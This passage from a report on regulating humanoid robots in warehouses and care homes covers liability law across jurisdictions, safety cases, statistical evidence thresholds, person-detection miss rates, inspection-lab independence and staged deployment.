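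British law is similar to the EU's but gives clearer protection to people who don't work for the employer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covers anyone a business puts at risk, including care-home residents. In the US, OSHA's rules protect only employees, and OSHA doesn't apply them to families who hire a carer for their own home.

### When a care robot becomes a medical device

The maker's stated purpose largely determines whether a robot is a medical device. Under EU law, medical devices include equipment meant to monitor or treat disease or to compensate for a disability. Under American law, they include equipment meant to treat or prevent disease or to affect the body's functions. The table shows the most likely classification for a humanoid.

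| What the maker sells the robot for | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying laundry and meals | machinery | ordinary product |
| Leading exercises for fun | machinery | ordinary product |
| Tracking vital signs to detect illness | medical device, class IIa or higher | medical device, usually class II |
| Lifting people with disabilities | medical device, probably class I, like a hoist | medical device, class I or II |

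Medical device classes run from low to high risk. In the EU, a notified body has to assess a class IIa device that measures someone's pulse, but the maker of a class I hoist can usually assess it alone. If authorities treat a lifting humanoid as a kind of hoist, it would get less outside scrutiny than a robot that takes a pulse, even though it is more dangerous. The AI Act wouldn't correct this, because AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessment.

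In the United States, hoists are exempt from the usual review before sale. The exemption does not cover a new device that uses fundamentally different technology, and a robot that balances on two legs and holds a person with AI-controlled arms almost certainly does. Its maker would have to convince the FDA, which regulates medical devices, that it is safe enough.

The maker's stated purpose for a robot also limits how staff can use it. If carers use a laundry robot to pull a resident out of a chair, the care home has gone beyond the instructions and would find it hard to defend itself after an accident.

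### What care inspectors can demand

Care inspectors can ask a care home to justify using a robot, though they don't approve robot models. In England, the Care Quality Commission enforces rules on safe care, suitable equipment and consent, and can prosecute a provider whose failings cause avoidable harm. A home would need to show training and maintenance records, and a risk assessment for each resident who comes into contact with the robot. If the robot lifts people, British rules on lifting equipment would probably require a competent person to examine it every six months.

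American nursing homes that receive federal money must keep their environment as free of accident hazards as possible and give residents adequate supervision. Federal rules also restrict physical restraints. A robot that held a resident in a chair, or kept standing in front of the resident, could count as a restraint even if nobody intended it to. Assisted-living homes instead follow state rules, which vary.

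If a robot is a medical device, an American nursing home must tell the maker within ten working days about any serious injury or death the robot may have caused. It must also report deaths to the FDA within that time. No equivalent federal duty exists for a robot that only carries laundry. Regulators could therefore learn much more about accidents with robots that lift residents than about ordinary humanoids falling in the same nursing home.

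### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan requires employers to fence off an industrial robot if it could endanger workers. The rule exempts robots whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less. Most humanoids that can carry a load are probably above that limit, since a knee that delivers 50 newton-metres while turning at two radians a second needs 100 watts. Since 2013, employers have been allowed to omit the fence if a risk assessment shows that contact would not endanger anyone, or if the robot and its installation follow the ISO standards for industrial robots. Those standards are written for robots with a base that can't fall over, so an employer using a walking robot would have to rely on the risk assessment.

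South Korea has a similar rule, with fences 1.8 m high. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act allows courts to imprison executives for at least a year if the executives' neglect of their safety duties causes a worker's death. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, including AI in medical devices.

China relies on its general laws on workplace safety and defective products. In 2024, industry bodies published non-binding guidelines in Shanghai under which makers of humanoids should protect human safety and dignity. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator proposed rules for AI that imitates a human personality. The draft rules, which could affect companion robots, would require providers to help older users name an emergency contact and forbid providers from imitating an older user's relatives.

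### Who pays for an injury

In the EU, the maker of a defective product must compensate people the product injures, even if the maker was not careless. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly extends this rule to software. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and products marketed before that day stay under the 1985 directive. The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* add that a developer of AI systems should count as a manufacturer.

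A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the needs of the group the product is meant for. A robot sold to care homes must therefore be safe around people who are slow, frail or confused, and its maker can't defend it by showing that a healthy adult would have stepped aside.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, or the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

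American product liability is mostly state law. Injured people can sue over a manufacturing flaw, a bad design or a missing warning. In a design case, they often have to show that a safer design was feasible, which usually requires hiring expensive experts. Courts also give them wide access to the maker's documents, and juries can sometimes award punitive damages.

A worker injured by a robot normally receives workers' compensation from the employer's insurance without having to prove fault. In return, the worker usually can't sue the employer. The worker can still sue the robot's maker, which gives makers a strong interest in how their customers use the robots.

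Insurers are becoming more cautious about AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. It is unclear whether such a clause would apply to a model that generates movements instead of text. A care home should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers the robot, including its learned software and any remote operators.

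### An injury after a software update

Suppose a walking humanoid delivers laundry in a care home. Its maker first sold the model in the spring of 2027. One night the maker sends an update meant to make the robot faster, but the new software often fails to detect people bent over a walking frame. The next morning the robot walks into an 86-year-old resident, who falls and breaks her hip.

In the EU, the resident would claim against the maker. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The EU directive removes that defence if the defect came from a software update within the maker's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that argument would be weak because a test with a walking frame would have revealed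 it.

If the maker is in China or the United States, the resident can claim against its European importer instead. If another company supplied the faulty model, that company is liable too. The maker must also correct the robots and immediately inform the authorities, who can ask for the log of software versions.

The care home is liable under national law for its own mistakes, such as ignoring a warning or leaving the robot unsupervised. These mistakes don't reduce what the maker owes the resident. If a court values her losses at €100,000 and blames the home for 30% of them, she can still collect the full €100,000 from the maker, which may then try to recover €30,000 from the home.

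In the United States, she would probably sue both the maker and the home. State inspectors could also penalise the home, but OSHA would have no role because she isn't an employee. In many states, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, so if the maker had gone bankrupt without insurance, she might receive only the home's $30,000 out of $100,000.

The result changes with the cause of the accident.

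| Cause | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's faulty update | maker, plus importer if the maker is abroad | maker, if she proves a defect or carelessness |
| Home installed another company's software without permission | whoever made the change, possibly as the legal "manufacturer" | home and software company; the maker would blame the change |
| Home refused a safety update | mainly the home | mainly the home |
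| Remote operator steered the robot into her | operator's employer; maker too, if the robot or its remote service was defective | operator's employer; maker too, if the robot was defective |
| Home ignored a limit in the instructions | home; maker too, if the misuse was foreseeable and the robot lacked protection against it | much the same |

The robot's logs would help tell these cases apart, but a care home can't count on getting them from the maker after an accident, so it should secure access in the purchase contract. It should also ask for notice of every update that affects how the robot moves or detects people, and for the right to test the update in an empty room first.

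## What evidence should be required before wide deployment?

To prevent injuries, regulators and buyers need to know how likely a robot is to injure someone before it is deployed, because laws and contracts only settle who pays afterward. Makers of humanoids have published little that would help. Several dangerous industries address this problem by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

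### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this robot will seriously injure someone in this aisle less than once in ten million hours". The context specifies the conditions under which the claim holds, including the software version, the floor and the people nearby. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that together would make it true. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result, a calculation or an operating record.

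According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the claim should also name the robot's tools, who has authority over it and how much risk is acceptable. The safety case should list the changes that would require new tests. Without these details, a maker could apply a narrow test result to untested uses.

Safety cases can also give false confidence. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Someone outside the project therefore has to look for flaws in the argument.

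### Totes and chairs

The table outlines two short safety cases. The last four rows are the steps of each argument.

| | Carrying totes in a shared aisle | Helping a resident out of a chair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | walking humanoid | humanoid on a wheeled base |
| Context | flat, dry floor; trained adults; top speed 0.5 m/s | resident who can bear some weight; carer within reach |
| Claim | no more serious injuries than when workers move the totes | no more serious injuries than with a carer and a hoist |
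| Detection | it detects everyone who comes near | it detects pain, refusal and buckling knees |
| Response | it stops in time | it lowers the resident back onto the chair |
| Normal movement | it doesn't fall | its grip holds the resident without injuring them |
| Backup | low speed and padding soften a collision | the carer can free the resident by hand |

The safety case for using humanoids in aisles shared with people lacks evidence at every step. No maker has published how often its humanoid fails to detect a person. The robot's stop function has no certified failure rate, and nobody outside the makers knows how often current models fall. Padding has softened impacts in tests, but none of those tests used a crash-test dummy.

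The evidence for letting robots move people into chairs is weaker still, even though wheels remove most of the danger of the robot falling. Researchers have tested transfers by the Japanese robot AIREC only on a light mannequin, which can't resist. Nobody has established how firmly a robot can safely grip a person with brittle bones.

A maker can also be wrong about how a robot will be used. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a therapist wanted residents to be able to lean on a robot that walked them to the therapy room. If a safety case assumes that residents will touch the robot only during a transfer, but they also lean on it whenever they pass, the safety case has to be extended to cover the leaning.

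Both claims depend on a comparison, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies as one type of argument. A comparison needs a baseline, and hoists don't have one because nobody counts the lifts that go well. Care homes could start counting them now, before any robot arrives.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The first step is usually a hazard analysis, in which a team lists what could go wrong, works out the causes and chooses a protection for each. This shows that the team has dealt with the hazards it thought of, but not that the list is complete. Carers and warehouse staff should take part because they know habits an engineer would miss, such as leaning on anything that looks sturdy.

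Component failure data work well for parts that wear out. For a switch, engineers start with B10D, the number of cycles by which 10% of switches of that type have failed dangerously. The mean time to a dangerous failure is B10D ÷ (0.1 × cycles per year), so a switch with a B10D of one million that operates 10,000 times a year has a mean time of 1,000 years. A neural network has no equivalent figure. Where such figures do exist, Ding and colleagues warn that they apply only to the parts they describe, so a different cell needs a new calculation.

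Stability and fall tests measure the whole robot. Testers can push, trip and load it until it falls, then drop it onto a dummy to see how badly it would injure someone. The number of trials matters. Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 for each kind of stop, but a robot that passed all 30 could still fail in nearly 10% of such stops.

Simulation can cover millions of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage, but friction, soft bodies and human behaviour are hard to model. For example, the stop predictor that Sun and colleagues trained missed more unsafe states when the simulated floor had more grip. Because an error in the simulator affects every simulated hour, three million simulated hours are not equivalent to three million real ones. A team can check a simulator by repeating a few hundred of its tests on the real robot.

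In fault injection, testers break something on purpose. They might freeze a camera image, disable a motor or cut the robot's connection, as Ding and colleagues did. This shows how the robot responds to a fault, but not how often the fault will occur. For robots with language models, *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) describes a similar recommendation that testers try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sounds.

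Trials with users reveal misunderstandings that engineers did not expect. Menon reports an experiment that linked a robot's social behaviour to how well it performed its safety tasks. Small trials are good at finding common problems but often miss rare ones. In a trial with 20 residents, a problem that affects one in ten residents has an 88% chance of appearing, while one that affects one in a hundred has only an 18% chance.

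During supervised operation, an attendant can step in before a mistake does harm, so a year without injuries shows only that the robot and the attendant are safe together. To judge whether the robot is safe on its own, the team has to count every intervention as a failure unless it can show that the robot would have recovered.

Monitoring robots in service provides the most realistic evidence, but only after people have been exposed to the risk. It can also miss detection failures, because a robot that doesn't detect a person may not log that anyone was there.

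Good evidence for one robot may be irrelevant to another. Nandi reports that surgeons used the da Vinci robot in 2.68 million procedures in 2024, but they controlled every movement, so this record is weak evidence about robots that act on their own. SRT-H, a surgical system that acts on its own, has clipped and cut eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Even if all eight attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%.

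### What 65,000 hours would prove

Suppose that dangerous events happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

The probability of seeing no events is 5% when λn is about 3. If the true rate, λ, were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one event would therefore have been more than 95%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

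Claims Journal reported that Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours, but gave no count of falls or other dangerous events. If there were none, the upper bound is

3 / 65,000 = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

At that rate, 1,000 robots each working 4,000 hours a year would have about 180 dangerous events a year. The record doesn't show that the rate is this high, but it doesn't rule it out either. The 2025 injury rate in American warehouses works out to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour worked, so an hour of a robot's work could be more dangerous than an hour of a person's, even after 65,000 hours without a dangerous event.

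Stronger claims need far more hours, and a single event raises the requirement by more than half.

| Rate to rule out (per hour) | Hours needed, no events | Hours needed, one event | Robots needed to finish in a year, no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 8 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 75 |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper edge of PL d) | 3 million | 4.7 million | 750 |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper edge of PL e) | 30 million | 47 million | 7,500 |

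The last column assumes 4,000 hours a year per robot. Schaeffler plans to have hundreds of Digit robots by 2030. If it ran 300 of them for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would take five years to reach three million hours.

The calculation also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same, but Digit's hours come from several versions of the robot at sites with very different workloads. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions against pooling evidence from mismatched conditions or from systems that share a cause of failure. Robots that run the same software, for example, can all make the same mistake on the same day.

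### Why hours behind barriers count for little

Digit spent all of its 65,000 hours behind barriers. Those hours can provide evidence about falls, dropped totes and breakdowns, which don't depend on whether anyone is nearby, but almost none about whether the robot would detect a worker and stop.

For robots that share space with people, the number of times a person approaches the robot is a better measure than hours of operation. If people approach it 30 times an hour, 100 hours in a shared aisle will test its person detector 3,000 times, which is more than years of work behind a fence would.

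A rate of dangerous events is also not the same as PFHD, which covers only breakdowns of a safety function. A robot with a dead sensor could work in an empty hall for a year without hurting anyone, and one whose parts all work could still walk into somebody. A simple model combines breakdowns and misses:

collisions per hour = a × (b + m) × u

Here a is the number of approaches per hour, b is the probability that the safety function is broken when an approach occurs, and m is the probability that a working detector misses the person. The last factor, u, is the probability that the person does not get out of the way and nothing else prevents the collision.

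Suppose the function has a PFHD of 10⁻⁶ and a daily check finds any fault, so a fault lasts 12 hours on average. Then b is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, m is 10⁻³. With 30 approaches an hour and one miss in 1,000 ending in a collision, the result is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, or one every 33,000 hours. Misses by working equipment cause almost 99% of these collisions, so making the hardware ten times more reliable would reduce the total by only about 1%.

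### Using a neural network to detect people

A learned detector can serve as a safety function only if its maker specifies whom it must detect, at what distance, in what light and how quickly. The maker then has to measure how often it fails.

ISO and the IEC are preparing rules for this. Their technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Digit 5's person detector is an example of AI inside a safety function, while a fixed speed limit on a robot arm with a learned controller is a conventional safeguard.

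A planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as covering risk factors, methods and system designs, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The scope of Part 1 does not mention a target detection rate, so robot makers and regulators would probably still have to agree on one for each use.

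Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify learned systems in safety-critical work. Part of the difficulty is that a system that performs well on average can still fail dangerously in exceptional cases. Daniele Pucci, CEO of the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case (*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

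Testers should measure how often a robot fails to detect a person during a whole approach, not in each image. If the robot's camera takes ten images a second and its detection network misses an upright worker in 10% of them, the network will almost certainly detect the worker within a second. But someone under a blanket may look the same in all ten images, and the network may miss them every time.

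To show that a detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000, testers need 3,000 varied approaches without a miss. They need a separate 3,000 for each group that might be harder to detect. In a warehouse, these groups include people who are kneeling or half hidden by a pallet. In a care home, they include people in wheelchairs, bent over walking frames or lying on the floor.

Adding a second sensor of a different kind can greatly reduce misses. If a camera system and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one person in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. For duplicated hardware, Ding and colleagues describe a conservative assumption that 10% of failures have a common cause. If the same share applied here, both sensors would miss about one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many. A person on the floor is a likely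 common cause, because the camera may not recognise the posture and the scanner's beam may pass above them.

A mathematical proof can show that a robot's safety monitor responds correctly to correct measurements, but it can't rule out errors in the measurements themselves. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a safety monitor for human-robot collaboration. It rates the current risk and picks a response. The paper uses the proof checker Lean to verify properties of the monitor, and demonstrates the monitor on seven representative situations.

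The detector also needs checks after delivery, because lenses get dirty, lighting changes and winter coats alter people's outlines. Agility Robotics calls for this kind of monitoring. Staff could wheel a dummy towards the robot 20 times each morning. This test would reveal a rise in the miss rate to one in ten on 88% of mornings, but a rise to one in 1,000 on only 2%. A daily test is therefore good for finding a broken or badly degraded detector, but finding smaller changes requires data from the whole fleet.

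### How independent is NVIDIA's inspection lab?

Agility has joined the inspection laboratory of NVIDIA, which makes the computer that runs Digit 5's person detector. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, "Halos Certified" means that NVIDIA's own experts have reviewed a product's design and documents.

Controls, Drives & Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026) reports that six certification companies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the lab as part of their certification process. Agility will use the lab to check Digit's safety software, AI and cybersecurity before an outside body certifies the finished robot.

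The American accreditation board ANAB has accredited NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) presents this as independent verification that the lab is competent, consistent and impartial. The terms in ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) are more modest, classifying the lab as a "Type C (second party) body" whose inspectors review documents.

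According to the Italian accreditation body Accredia, a type A inspection body is fully independent of what it inspects. Types B and C belong to organisations that may design, sell or use the inspected items, and a type C body need not be a separate part of its organisation. European Accreditation gives the example of an inspection body owned by a gas cylinder supplier, which can't be type A because its parent has an interest in the cylinders passing. NVIDIA has a similar interest in robots passing, because that helps it sell more computers.

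The inspection criteria also come partly from NVIDIA. For industrial systems, the June 2025 version of the certificate lists NVIDIA's own application note, which is based on public standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. For AI in safety functions, the main document is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO wrote for cars. NVIDIA launched its robotics programme a year after that version of the certificate, so the criteria may have changed.

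A supplier's lab, such as NVIDIA's, can find mistakes in how a robot maker has connected and configured the supplier's computer. An outside test is still needed to measure how often the robot falls or fails to detect people, which a document review cannot do. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes how the required independence of verification varies with how critical the system is. A robot that could fall on someone should be treated as highly critical. Buyers should ask the final certifier which results it checked itself and which it accepted from NVIDIA.

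### Software updates

An update can make a robot both better at its job and more dangerous. A robot that walks faster may need more distance to stop, and a retrained detector may recognise more boxes but fewer kneeling workers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI models for robots, points out that an update can invalidate earlier safety claims by changing either the robot's behaviour or how well its safety monitor fits that behaviour. Testers therefore have to try the new model together with its monitor, filters and fallback controller.

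How much retesting a robot needs after an update depends on what changed. A new balance controller invalidates most of the existing evidence about falls, while new colours for the status lights do not affect it. The safety case should state in advance which tests each kind of update requires, because a maker that waits until an update is ready will be tempted to choose the fewest tests.

Another overview with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), recommends that makers verify where a software update came from, test the affected safety functions, release the update in stages and keep a way to restore the old version. It cites UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates in cars, as a model. It also calls for a recall system, because software can't repair worn brakes or gearboxes.

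Staged updates catch only frequent faults. If ten robots run new software for 300 hours each without a dangerous event, the upper bound on the rate of such events is still one per 1,000 hours. The maker should therefore also replay recordings of earlier near misses and check that the new software handles them at least as well as the old.

### Incident reports

Serious injuries should be rare, so relying on them to reveal faults would be slow, and it would let people get hurt. Falls, unexpected contacts, and failures to detect people or to stop happen more often and can reveal the same faults. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) develops a classification of such warning signs for humanoids in industry. A shared classification would let makers and regulators compare their reports.

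Every count also needs the number of hours or approaches over which it was recorded. For example, ten falls in 65,000 hours would give a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. This would be far more useful to a buyer than the total hours alone.

Companies have little reason to publish such numbers if their competitors don't. A legal duty that applied to all of them would remove the disadvantage of publishing alone. The American road safety regulator set a precedent in 2021 when it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Reports from care homes and private homes should contain no more video or personal data than investigators need.

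### Staged release and rules for stopping

Makers can collect evidence without exposing many people to risk at once. Nandi describes a proposal in which healthcare robots would have to pass six gates, with safety checks throughout their working life. The table shows a simpler sequence for the two examples.

| Who is exposed | Warehouse | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | test hall with dummies | mock bedroom with mannequins |
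| Trained volunteers | one aisle, with an attendant | staff who play the part of residents |
| A few ordinary users | ten robots on normal shifts | residents who can give consent, with a carer holding the stop control |
| More people | one new site at a time | one new group of residents at a time |

Each stage needs a rule, written before it begins, for moving on to the next. Suppose ten robots each work 500 hours, for a total of 5,000, and the buyer wants to reject any model that falls once or more per 1,000 hours. The rule might be to continue only if the robots fall at most once in total. A model that falls once per 1,000 hours would average five falls in the trial and have only a 4% chance of passing, while one that falls once per 10,000 hours would have a 91% chance. Falls with nobody nearby count too, because someone could be nearby the next time.

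Some events should stop the trial immediately, regardless of its overall results. Obvious candidates are a serious injury, a fall by the robot within reach of a person, and a failed protective stop. Restarting should require approval from someone who doesn't depend on the project's success.

### What to ask for

A regulator can demand information that a single customer could never get. It should ask makers for:

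- a safety case for each type of use, reviewed by an outside body that can reject it
- results of fall, stopping and detection tests, including the number of trials and every failure
- crash-test measurements for the head and for frail bodies
- yearly counts of falls, contacts, missed people and interventions, with hours behind barriers listed separately
- rapid reports of serious events, and a recall plan

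An employer mainly needs to know whether the maker's evidence applies to its own building:

- the exact scope of each certificate, and whether it covers staying upright
- stopping distances at every permitted speed with the heaviest load, repeated on the employer's own floor
- detection results for workers who kneel, carry boxes or step out from behind racks
- the number of times per shift that staff have to help the robot, and a safe way to reach it
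- contact with earlier customers, including any who ended their trials

A care provider should treat each task as a separate decision and ask for:

- tests with people like its own residents, including those who use walking frames or may be on the floor
- a demonstration, with a mannequin, of its own staff freeing someone after the robot fails halfway through a transfer
- a list of residents who should not be near the robot, and how often staff should review it
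- the total staff time per task, including set-up, charging and cleaning
- the longest wait for remote help at night
- a comparison with the simplest device that could do the job, such as a hoist or a wheeled cart

### The cost of waiting

Critics can fairly object that all this takes years, while care homes are short of staff now. Carers injure their backs every day, and residents wait in bed because nobody is free to lift them. Also, if a rule required three million hours of evidence before any use, nobody could collect those hours. Michael Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone who used AI for safety today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that people might one day have to explain why they left it out.

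The objection to fixed hour requirements is valid, and staged release addresses it by starting a few robots on low-risk work and collecting evidence as they operate. A wheeled robot that carries laundry at walking pace or slower needs far less evidence than one that holds a resident, and it could free carers' time much sooner.

Robots that lift residents warrant caution. American nursing assistants have roughly 150 musculoskeletal injuries a year per 10,000 workers, so a home with 30 nursing assistants would expect about one such injury every two years. If the home has 73,000 transfers a year, a robot would have to drop someone less than once in about 160,000 transfers for drops to be rarer than the staff injuries it could prevent. Not every drop causes an injury, but one that breaks an old person's hip can be fatal, whereas most back strains heal.

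The robot would need to complete about 480,000 transfers without a drop to show a drop rate below one in 160,000. Thirteen such homes could do that in six months. Such a trial is feasible once a robot has passed the earlier stages, but no humanoid is close to passing them, so today's delay is mainly due to the robots' limited abilities. Hoists can already spare carers much of the strain, and a home that wants fewer injuries this year would do better to buy more hoists and schedule enough staff to use them.
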